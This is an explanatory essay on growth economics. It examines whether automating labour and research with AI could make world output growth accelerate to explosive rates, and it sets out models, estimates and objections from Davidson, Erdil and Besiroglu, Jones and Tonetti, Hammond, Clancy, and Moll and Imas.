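Growth stopped accelerating, but it did not fade away. At the economic frontier, meaning the richest and most technologically advanced countries, income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. The ideas equation can account for this. In the earlier example, with λ at 1, β at 2 and 4% more researchers a year, technology settled at 2% growth. Dividing the equation by A shows what holds it there:

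growth rate of A = δ·R^λ / A^β

If technology grows by 3% a year, the bottom of the fraction grows by about 6% and the top by 4%, so the growth rate falls. If technology grows by 1%, the bottom grows by about 2% and the growth rate rises. At 2%, the top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth rate does not change.

The twentieth century looked much like this. Research effort grew exponentially, and growth in income per person stayed constant. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately sustained the steady rate.

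On this account, 2% growth in rich economies is not permanent. A rising share of people going into research can delay a slowdown, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century. If the number of researchers in the example stopped growing, technology's growth rate would fall from 2% to 1% in 25 years and to 0.4% in a century.

Economists have also found it hard to explain why growth should be exactly exponential over the long run. Most models that try produce such growth only if some parameter has one precise value. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, β must be exactly zero, and growth explodes if it is even slightly lower. Davidson discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto that avoids this problem. In it, larger markets attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly at just the rate that keeps growth steady. But the number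 of firms in that model grows faster than the number of people, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson ended up more inclined to see steady growth as a temporary phase that will be followed by either slower or faster growth.

### Roodman's forecast so far

Roodman's model of world output does not include a demographic transition. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

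A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and his median singularity in 2047 reasonably approximates the model's central path, since it reaches 30% growth in about 2041. On that curve, output should have grown by 6.8% in 2020, and growth should have risen every year to 8.4% in 2025.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the standard estimates of world growth. According to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), output fell by 2.7% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, rose by 6.7% in 2021 as economies reopened, and then grew by 3.3% to 3.8% a year through 2025. From 2019 to 2025, output rose by about 19%, compared with 55% on the hyperbola. Later revisions barely change this. In July the IMF raised its estimate of growth in 2025 from 3.4% to 3.5%, according to figures from the Australian Industry Group (2026). In October it forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to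 ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), whereas the hyperbola gives 8.8%.

Six years of data cannot refute a forecast whose range runs to 2065, particularly when the model allows for random shocks and the period began with a large one, the pandemic. But the pandemic explains only part of the shortfall, since growth in 2024 and 2025 was still less than half of what the curve implied. Even a singularity in 2063, the late end of Roodman's 95% range, would have implied growth of about 31% over the six years. The model had also already predicted too much growth for every observation since 1990.

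### Rejecting the dates but keeping the mechanism

Davidson argues that these misses are to be expected. Roodman's model assumes that labour is accumulable, which stopped being true at the frontier around 1880, so its forecasts for later years should be too high, as they were. On this view, slow growth since then is not evidence against the old feedback loop, and there is no reason to trust the dates of 2043 and 2047 unless something makes labour accumulable again. AI and robots that could replace human workers would do that, because a richer economy could build more of them. The date of any new acceleration would then depend on when such machines arrived, which cannot be inferred from a curve fitted to past output.

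One can also reasonably conclude that the old trend is poor evidence that growth will accelerate again, because the acceleration at the frontier ended more than a century ago and the years since then have by far the best data. Defenders of almost any failed forecast can name a condition that stopped holding. The growth models that combine the old feedback loop with falling fertility were built long after fertility fell, so their fit to twentieth-century data is not a successful prediction.

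Evidence other than growth rates supports Davidson's defence that a condition for acceleration was missing: fertility did fall as incomes rose. But this defence explains only the errors after 1880. Output up to 1820 also grew faster than Roodman's model predicted, and the link between output and population was still intact then, so the demographic transition cannot explain that error. Davidson accepts that the Industrial Revolution involved important structural changes that the feedback loop leaves out. The historical record therefore gives some support to the loop as one cause of past acceleration, but very little to any date forecast from it.

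### How steady-growth forecasts would have done

The usual alternative, assuming that growth will continue at its recent rate, has also failed badly. On Kremer's figures, world population grew by an average of 0.25% a year from 1500 to 1800. Projecting that rate forward from 1800 gives 1.3 billion people in 1960, less than half the actual number. A simple hyperbola (ε = 1) through the 1500 and 1800 populations gives 2.2 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

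The table shows that comparison and two later ones. The steady forecast in the second row continues the 2% growth of the 1960s. The one in the third row continues the 3.3% average annual growth in world output between 2008 and 2017.

| Quantity | Steady growth | Hyperbola | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1960, projected from 1500 and 1800 | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Population in 2020, projected from about 1960 | 9.9 billion | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
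| Rise in world output, 2019 to 2025 | 22% | 55% | 19% |

The hyperbola forecast growth more accurately than steady growth did until most of the world had gone through the demographic transition, and less accurately afterwards. This fits Davidson's explanation, but the support is weak because there are only three comparisons and they were made with hindsight, using figures from Kremer that nobody had in 1800.

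Davidson argues that 30% growth shouldn't be rejected just because it is far above anything on record, since the same reasoning would have failed before. In Roodman's data, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, each time going well beyond its previous range. The first two dates depend on very uncertain ancient and medieval estimates, but the last rise is beyond dispute.

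For forecasts of the next few years, Davidson would rely more on the recent steady growth, because the data on it are newer and better. For longer forecasts, the much longer history of acceleration should count for more, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a run to rule out another acceleration.

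## Why might automating labour make the economy's growth accelerate again?

Since the demographic transition, labour has been the one major input to production that does not grow with output. If firms could build AI and robots to do people's work, Kremer's feedback loop might start again, with machines in place of people.

### Why more machines alone are not enough

Economists often write output as

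Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is capital's share of output, roughly a third. If firms double their machines and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. At first people get more done, but eventually there is nobody left to use them. Machines also wear out, so without new technology or new workers the economy ends up spending all its investment on replacements, and growth stops.

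Doubling both workers and machines would double output, because firms could build a second copy of every factory and staff it in the same way. The copies could use existing designs, so output would double without any new technology. If technology also doubled, output would quadruple.

When output rises by more than the inputs do, economists speak of increasing returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu work out what follows if every input is accumulable. Suppose that doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^d. Then output obeys the general growth equation with

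ε = 1 − 1/d

At d = 1 growth is exponential, and at any higher value it is hyperbolic. (Their main text uses a simpler exponent with the same dividing line.)

### Following the loop round

Suppose machines can do every job in production, and firms divide their investment between ordinary equipment and machines that act as workers. K and L then grow together, and the equation reduces to Y = A·K, where K now counts both sorts of machine. The stock of machines grows at the rate

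growth rate of K = s·A − w

where s is the share of output that firms invest and w is the share of machines that wears out each year. What happens next depends on A.

- **Technology stands still.** The growth rate is constant. It may be much higher than today's, but growth is only exponential.
- **Technology improves from outside**, for example because human researchers carry on as before. Each machine now yields more output every year, so the machines multiply faster and faster. As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it, the robots might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. The growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date.
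- **Machines also do the research.** Research effort now grows with output, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

The exponent for automated research takes only a few steps to find. By the ideas equation, technology's growth rate is proportional to Y^λ/A^β if research receives a fixed share of output. The growth rate of machines is roughly proportional to A. As growth accelerates, the two rates rise in step, so A must be proportional to Y^λ/A^β, which makes it proportional to Y^(λ/(1+β)). Output's growth rate follows A, and therefore

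ε = λ/(1 + β)

This is above zero however large β is, because the machines can multiply without new ideas, and their growing numbers keep research going even if ideas rapidly get harder to find. With λ at 1 and Bloom's estimate of 3.1 for β, ε is 0.24.

The table compares the three cases in an economy where investment adds 15% to the stock of machines in the first year and 5% wears out. Where technology improves, it initially does so by 2% a year. With automated research, λ is 1 and β is 3.

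| Year | Technology fixed: output (growth) | Technology improves from outside: output (growth) | Machines do the research: output (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (12%) | 1 (12%) |
| 10 | 2.7 (10%) | 3.9 (15%) | 4.4 (19%) |
| 20 | 7.4 (10%) | 22 (19%) | 63 (40%) |
| 25 | 12 (10%) | 61 (22%) | 1,100 (87%) |

With automated research, growth passes 30% in about year 17, and the equation reaches infinity between years 29 and 30. With outside progress, growth passes 30% only in about year 39. The initial 10% is an assumption, and a lower figure would make all of these dates later.

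People might respond to such growth by saving less, which would slow the loop. But Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on saving keeps rising. Growth would stop accelerating only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

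### When machines count as workers

The argument can work even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. In many of the models Davidson reviews, the condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is above 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes, but if σ is above 1, enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers.

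Most estimates put σ at or below 1 today. The economist William Nordhaus searched US data up to 2014 for signs of a coming growth explosion, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Davidson reports that five of Nordhaus's seven tests showed no movement towards an explosion, and that the other two showed movement too slow to produce one before about 2100. According to Trammell and Korinek, extending the analysis to 2025 doesn't change the result. This is good evidence that the loop has not started, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all work, because such AI would change σ itself.

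Firms would eventually adopt such machines even if the machines stopped getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all of a worker's tasks at some price, and wages keep rising, hiring the worker will eventually cost more than using the machine. If machines do get cheaper, this would happen sooner.

### How cheap an AI worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth: increasing returns, a one-off surge from rapid automation, and an AI workforce that could grow very fast even if technology stood still.

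They estimate how fast from US figures for output, capital and employment, with labour's share of output at 70%. If an AI system that does one person's work costs c dollars to build and wear is negligible, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

Their best guess for c is about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips when they wrote and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for Western countries.

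The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and growth at the same investment rate would be only about 6%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a current industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%.

Depreciation matters even more, because AI chips become obsolete within a few years. If all machines lost 30% of their value each year, investing 20% of output would only replace what was lost, and the economy would not grow. Growing 30% a year would then require investing about 40% of output, which East Asian economies have done. Cheaper chips would make fast growth easier, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of the chips tenfold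 in a little over eight years. By this calculation, explosive growth without better technology looks possible, but only if AI workers, including any robots they need, become much cheaper than most machinery is now.

### A surge that looks like an explosion

Automation could also raise output by a large amount once, without permanently raising the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu model the economy as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary. Machines become so plentiful in most tasks that only a fraction f of them still limits output. Output then rises by a factor of

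(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a tenth of tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. The economy gains a factor of ten by moving its people and equipment into the remaining tasks, and another factor of ten because those tasks now have abundant supplies of everything else to work with.

If the 100-fold rise took 17 years, growth would average 31% a year. Over 40 years it would average 12%, which is too slow to count as explosive.

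A surge of this kind can be impossible to distinguish from hyperbolic growth while it lasts. Suppose machines take over 5% of the original tasks every year and σ is 0.5. Growth starts at 10% a year, passes 30% after about 13 years and reaches 100% in year 18, when a tenth of the tasks remain. Until then, output follows the hyperbolic equation exactly, with ε at 0.5, even though the economy has no feedback loop. If the remaining tasks can't be automated, growth then collapses. By that point growth would have been explosive for nearly five years, and a curve fitted to those years would reach a singularity two years later.

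Even if tasks are automated at a steady pace, growth accelerates because most of it comes near the end, when automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their three arguments. It depends on machines becoming almost limitlessly productive at the tasks they take over. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do now, even complete automation could not raise output more than tenfold. Companies might also take decades to adopt the machines.

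### Automating research alone does less

AI companies are trying to automate research, but people might still do most physical production long after they succeed. Trammell and Korinek expect automating research alone to raise long-run growth less than automating production would, because automated production would let machines build more machines.

If production still needs people, output is roughly A·L, and the economy can add machines for research only as fast as that output grows. Growth then accelerates only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, which is the same condition as for software with a fixed stock of chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about a third for the US economy. At that value, automated research would slow down unless the population kept growing. With population growth of 1% a year, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth rate from about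 0.33% a year to 0.5%. If machines did the production instead of people, output could grow as fast as machines could build more machines.

Growth could still be rapid during the changeover. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers worldwide. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. They accept that r may be well above 1 for chips and software, in which case automated research could be explosive by itself.

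In some other growth models, automating research can leave growth unchanged or even reduce it. Firms in these models pay for research because an innovation earns profits until a rival produces something better. If AI shortens that period, firms have less reason to invest.

The comparison between automating research and automating production matters less if the first leads to the second. Working out how to automate a factory or a building site is research, so automated researchers would probably speed up the development of machines that can do production. Davidson finds this the most convincing reason to expect that automating research would lead to explosive growth. The argument depends on robots as well as software, and the growth models do not show how long after research production would be automated.

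### Does the argument balance on a knife edge?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects that these results follow trivially from an assumption about returns. In the equation Y = A·K, the exponent on K is 1, so doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If the exponent is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth from accumulating machines eventually dies out. If it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge result and distrust it because nothing guarantees that the real exponent is exactly 1.

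A natural test is to add an input that nobody can make more of, such as land:

Y = A·K^a·(land)^(1−a)

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of output at under 5%, so a is about 0.95. The next table adds land, with a 5% share of output, to the earlier example.

| | 30% growth without land | 30% growth with land |
|---|---|---|
| Technology fixed | Never (steady 10%) | Never (growth slowly fades) |
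| Technology improves from outside | Year 39, output up 2,500-fold | Year 84, output up about 40 million-fold |
| Machines do the research | Year 17, output up 22-fold | Year 21, output up 40-fold |

With fixed technology, Hammond is right that growth dies out, but it does so extremely slowly. After the stock of machines has grown a thousandfold, it is still growing at 5.6% a year, and it would have to grow more than three billionfold before growth stopped. With outside technological progress, land keeps growth from accelerating without limit, and growth instead approaches a ceiling of g/(1−a), where g is technology's growth rate. The ceiling here is 40% a year, but output would have to grow by an impossible amount before growth got close to it. The objection is therefore a serious one in these two cases, at least against the claim that growth would keep accelerating.

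It has much less force when machines also do the research. The earlier steps, with land included, give

ε = (λ − β·(1−a)) / (1 + β·a)

The top line is Kremer's formula for population, with machines in place of people. The bottom line appears because machines take time to build, whereas Kremer assumed that population adjusted to technology immediately. Growth is hyperbolic when a + r is above 1, as Erdil and Besiroglu derive. If r is 0.32, growth is hyperbolic for any a above 0.68. Land's share would have to rise from less than 5% to 32% before the acceleration stopped. In this model, growth is exactly exponential only if a + r equals 1.

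The same condition helps explain why growth isn't accelerating now. Labour is currently the main input that more output cannot increase, so a is only about 0.4 and a + r is well below 1. In a related model that Davidson examines, people and machines share the work in both production and research. For growth to accelerate in that model, capital's share of output would have to rise from about 40% to above 75%, a large increase but still short of full automation.

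Hammond has a better argument about r. He expects it to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, because research, like everything else, has diminishing returns. He also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to get better at making pizza, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and much of what it has learned is useless for making them.

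With land's share at 5%, growth could still accelerate if r fell from 0.32 to just above 0.05. But the acceleration would become very weak well before r fell that far, and might never bring growth to 30% a year. As Hammond notes, economists have done little to measure these returns, and nobody has measured them in an economy anything like a fully automated one. He expects AI to raise growth dramatically but temporarily, and struggles to imagine 30% a year being sustained.

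The land model also assumes that land's share stays constant. If machines could not easily make up for a shortage of land or some other natural resource, that resource's share would rise as the economy grew, and growth would stop accelerating once the share exceeded r. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before then if both production and research are automated soon.

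### How likely the proponents think it is

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He puts its probability at more than 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the same work he puts the overall probability at about 30%, which is compatible with the first figure because that figure is only a lower bound.

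Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, by which they mean a probability between 33% and 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low, but also think high confidence is unwarranted because the models have never been tested under such conditions.

They reach this verdict after considering nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and people's preference for human service. They think five of these each have a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth, and the other four each have a 1% to 10% chance. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would imply about a 24% chance that none succeeded. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is higher because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, since AI that was good enough at solving problems to get round one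 bottleneck would probably get round others too. Much of the difference between 24% and even odds therefore depends on a judgement about how capable AI would be, which can't be derived from the growth equations.

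## Could the tasks AI does slowly or badly hold back the whole economy?

The growth models that accelerate fastest assume machines can do every job. If machines could do only most jobs, the remaining ones might limit how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call such a job a weak link, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Better parts elsewhere in the shuttle could not have made up for the seals.

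Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that some services hardly become more productive. A Mozart string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play as it did in the eighteenth century. Meanwhile, factories produce more per worker and pay higher wages, so orchestras have to raise pay too to keep their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want both, a growing share of their spending goes to the services that improve slowly, and the economy's growth slows towards the rate at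 which those services improve.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy uses a simplified version of their model to explain why past automation never made growth accelerate. Suppose inventing new technology takes a great many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over half of the tasks and do them instantly, the other half still take as long as before. Progress speeds up only if the people who used to do the automated half retrain and help with the rest. Each remaining task then has twice as many people working on it, and progress is twice as fast.

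Suppose that machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, and that each task needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of work and growth held steady. Growth would become explosive only if machines took over tasks much faster than before, or took over all of them.

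### What free software would be worth

How tightly a weak link limits output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists usually combine tasks with the formula

Y = (Σ aᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, aᵢ is the weight of that task, and Σ means adding up over all tasks. At σ = 0, output depends only on the scarcest task, and more of anything else is useless. At σ = 0.5, two equally important tasks combine as

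Y = 1/(½/Y₁ + ½/Y₂)

Starting from one unit of each task, doing ten times as much of one task raises output by 82%, and doing an unlimited amount of it only doubles output. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no such limit on output.

The ceiling can be worked out from cost shares, which are easier to observe than the number of tasks. In a competitive market, a task's share of total costs equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Suppose that tasks with a combined cost share of s become free, so that firms can have as much of them as they like. Output then rises for two reasons:

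- **The free tasks stop limiting output.** With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero and a share 1−s of the sum remains. Applying the outer exponent shows that output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).
- **People and equipment move.** The remaining tasks used to get a share 1−s of all resources. If they now get everything, each has 1/(1−s) times as much as before, and output rises by that factor again.

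Multiplying the two factors gives the most that output can rise:

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the earlier formula for a one-off surge from automation, with cost shares in place of the number of tasks. The table shows the factor by which output rises, with and without the movement of people and equipment.

| Cost share that becomes free | σ = 0, nobody moves | σ = 0, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
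|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most 4% in these examples, even though software is what AI has been best at producing so far. The last tasks to become free matter far more. At σ = 0.5, making 95% of tasks free instead of 90% raises the ceiling on output from 100 times its original level to 400 times.

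Published estimates depend heavily on whether people move. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) suppose that machines become infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of US output. With σ at 0.3, they calculate that output would rise by only 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a newer figure from the published version of Jones's essay, a 19% rise in output when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

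Both calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If these workers were as useful in the remaining jobs as the people already there, output would rise by 78% in the first calculation and by 138% in the second. Accountants would need time to become electricians, so the gain would probably start near the original, lower figures and grow as people retrained. Those lower figures therefore understate the eventual value of free cognitive work.

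### What machines have contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much automation has contributed to past growth. They studied total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional workers and machines. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

In the model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, but the benefit comes later because machines keep improving faster than people do.

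To measure the benefit, the researchers needed to know which tasks machines had taken over. No official statistics record this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

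Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also calculated that if firms had kept adopting better machines, but only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered.

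The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

The evidence that σ is well below 1 is better. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ between tasks, because they include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. Computing's share of income is further evidence. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, this share should have risen as computing became cheap and plentiful. In US private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

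### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts come from a model with a feedback loop. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the ideas equation, they set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to Bloom's estimate.

The model has two scenarios, both with the same σ. In the slow one, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have since 1950, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast one, they improve as quickly as machines in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people.

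The results have changed several times. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed newer paths than the ones in the March draft of the paper:

- **Slow scenario:** growth rises from 2% a year to about 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080. Income per person in 2060 is 15% higher than it would have been with steady growth.
- **Fast scenario:** growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2040, income per person is 3.2 times what steady growth would have given, and by 2050 it is 23.5 times.

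Growth in the fast scenario starts at 4.7%, which is already more than twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti consider both scenarios extreme and expect something in between.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario of the March draft, these two futures look the same for about 75 years. In the fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

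In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The March draft measures the strength of the feedback loop in this case with a single number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is about 2 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. Growth in the slow scenario eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that it is still below 3% in 2080. By the paper's approximate formula, the slow scenario would cross the threshold if machines took over 1.8% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7%. The ChatGPT estimates are much too rough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. They are better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly if automation continued at its past pace.

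### Will the hard tasks stay hard?

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt they will last as long as the slow scenario implies. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor predicted in July 2026 that by about 2030 AI would outperform people at any of these jobs that economic growth requires. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast scenario.

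The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and that the slow forecasts come almost entirely from the low σ, which was 0.2 in the version the blogger read. But the two scenarios share the same σ, and growth in 2040 is 2.3% in one and 13% in the other, which suggests that the forecasts also depend heavily on how fast machines improve and take over tasks. This helps the blogger's case, because past data are a weak guide to that speed if AI can learn almost any job. The data Jones and Tonetti used end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

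The prediction about 2030 has less support. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete and argues that the trend will carry over to physical work. That growth has been measured mostly on software tasks, where an AI system can try something thousands of times at almost no cost. Robots have to be built and maintained, and mistakes with patients or wiring are expensive.

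Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more general criticism. There is little about the model that is specific to AI, and an economist could have built most of it ten years ago. Coey was writing about an earlier version than the March draft, but several of the objections apply to both:

- **Research can aim at the weak links.** In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together. In reality, the slowest tasks become the most expensive, so companies have the most to gain from automating them.
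- **AI may change the research process.** It could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. In the ideas equation, λ would rise or β would fall, whereas the model keeps both at values estimated from the past.
- **AI can improve AI.** The model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI progress running ahead of progress in everything else.

Clancy has a good answer to the argument about aiming research at weak links. Companies have always had this incentive, it has become stronger as wages have risen, and they spend far more on research than they did a century ago. Yet growth did not accelerate. An estimate of automation based on the past already includes the effect of companies attacking their bottlenecks. Coey's other two objections concern changes that have no close precedent, so Clancy cannot use history to answer them in the same way. Coey also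 concedes that it is much easier to suggest such extensions than to model them.

Besiroglu replies to Clancy that AI differs from earlier machines, which each automated a small part of production and often required factories to reorganise before using them. AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once with less reorganisation. Making it more capable also depends partly on adding computing power, which companies can buy much faster than they can train engineers.

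Besiroglu also argues that incomplete automation would be enough. Even if AI could never do 25% of tasks, he thinks automating the rest could raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold. By the ceiling formula, if the automated tasks account for 75% of costs, a tenfold rise requires a σ of at least 0.4, and a hundredfold rise requires about 0.7, which is at the top of the range of estimates. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, output could still rise about sevenfold. Growth would then average 14% a year if the rise took 15 years, or about 5% if it took 40.

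Other models do produce very fast growth from partial automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, the research organisation's model of AI and the economy, in which growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports growth of about 15% if AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030. These results are consistent with the ceiling, which limits how far output can rise, not how fast. But at σ = 0.5, if the tasks that make up 30% of costs became free, output could at most double, which takes less than four years at 20% growth. For growth to stay that high, machines would have to keep taking over more tasks.

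Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times the past century's average, lasting ten years or more. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. They agreed that explosive growth would most likely require either accelerating or complete automation. Besiroglu added that a stubborn bottleneck might only postpone the explosion and make it more sudden. That follows from the formula, but only if somebody eventually automates the last tasks.

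### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think that AI capabilities are already exploding but that economic growth will not do the same soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money on a related forecast. They consider 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, and even that would double income in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6% a year would increase income tenfold over the same period.

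They accept that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion. In their view, double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold together:

- Companies automate work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
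- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

#### Fast adoption

Of the five, fast adoption is probably the hardest to meet in 10 to 15 years. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless cars finished a desert race in 2005. If AI eventually made an economy ten times richer but adoption took 50 years, growth would average only 4.7% a year.

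Besiroglu argues that AI can slot into existing jobs, which is a reason to expect faster adoption this time. His argument is strongest for work that people already do remotely, where a company could send an AI system the same instructions it sends an employee. But many jobs are messier than their descriptions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, with higher pay, and Jones argues that this is because reading scans is only one part of the job.

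#### Continued spending on what machines make

The condition about spending is Baumol's cost disease again. Official statisticians calculate GDP growth roughly by weighting the growth of each kind of output by its share of spending. If machine-made goods become cheap and people spend the savings elsewhere, the fastest-growing part of the economy gets less and less weight.

Suppose half of spending goes to things that machines make, whose output grows by 30% a year, and half goes to things that people make, whose output grows by 1%. Total growth starts at 15.5%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, machine-made things fall to 22% of spending after five years and 7% after ten, and total growth drops to 7.4% and then to just over 3%. Growth would stay in double digits only if machines kept taking over work that people still do.

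Some tasks may stay human even when machines can do them perfectly well, because people may prefer that a human do them. Moll and Imas use the term "relational goods" for goods whose value depends partly on a human providing them. For example, parents may insist on human teachers, and fans may not pay to watch robots play football.

Erdil and Besiroglu do not think a preference for human service decisively rules out explosive growth. The ceiling formula supports this view if the preference is narrow. If people insisted on human labour for 10% of what they now buy, and everyone else moved into that work, output could rise up to tenfold at σ = 0 and a hundredfold at σ = 0.5. At 50%, it could rise only twofold and fourfold. A strong preference would thus leave room for years of explosive growth if it covered a few services, but not if it covered half the economy.

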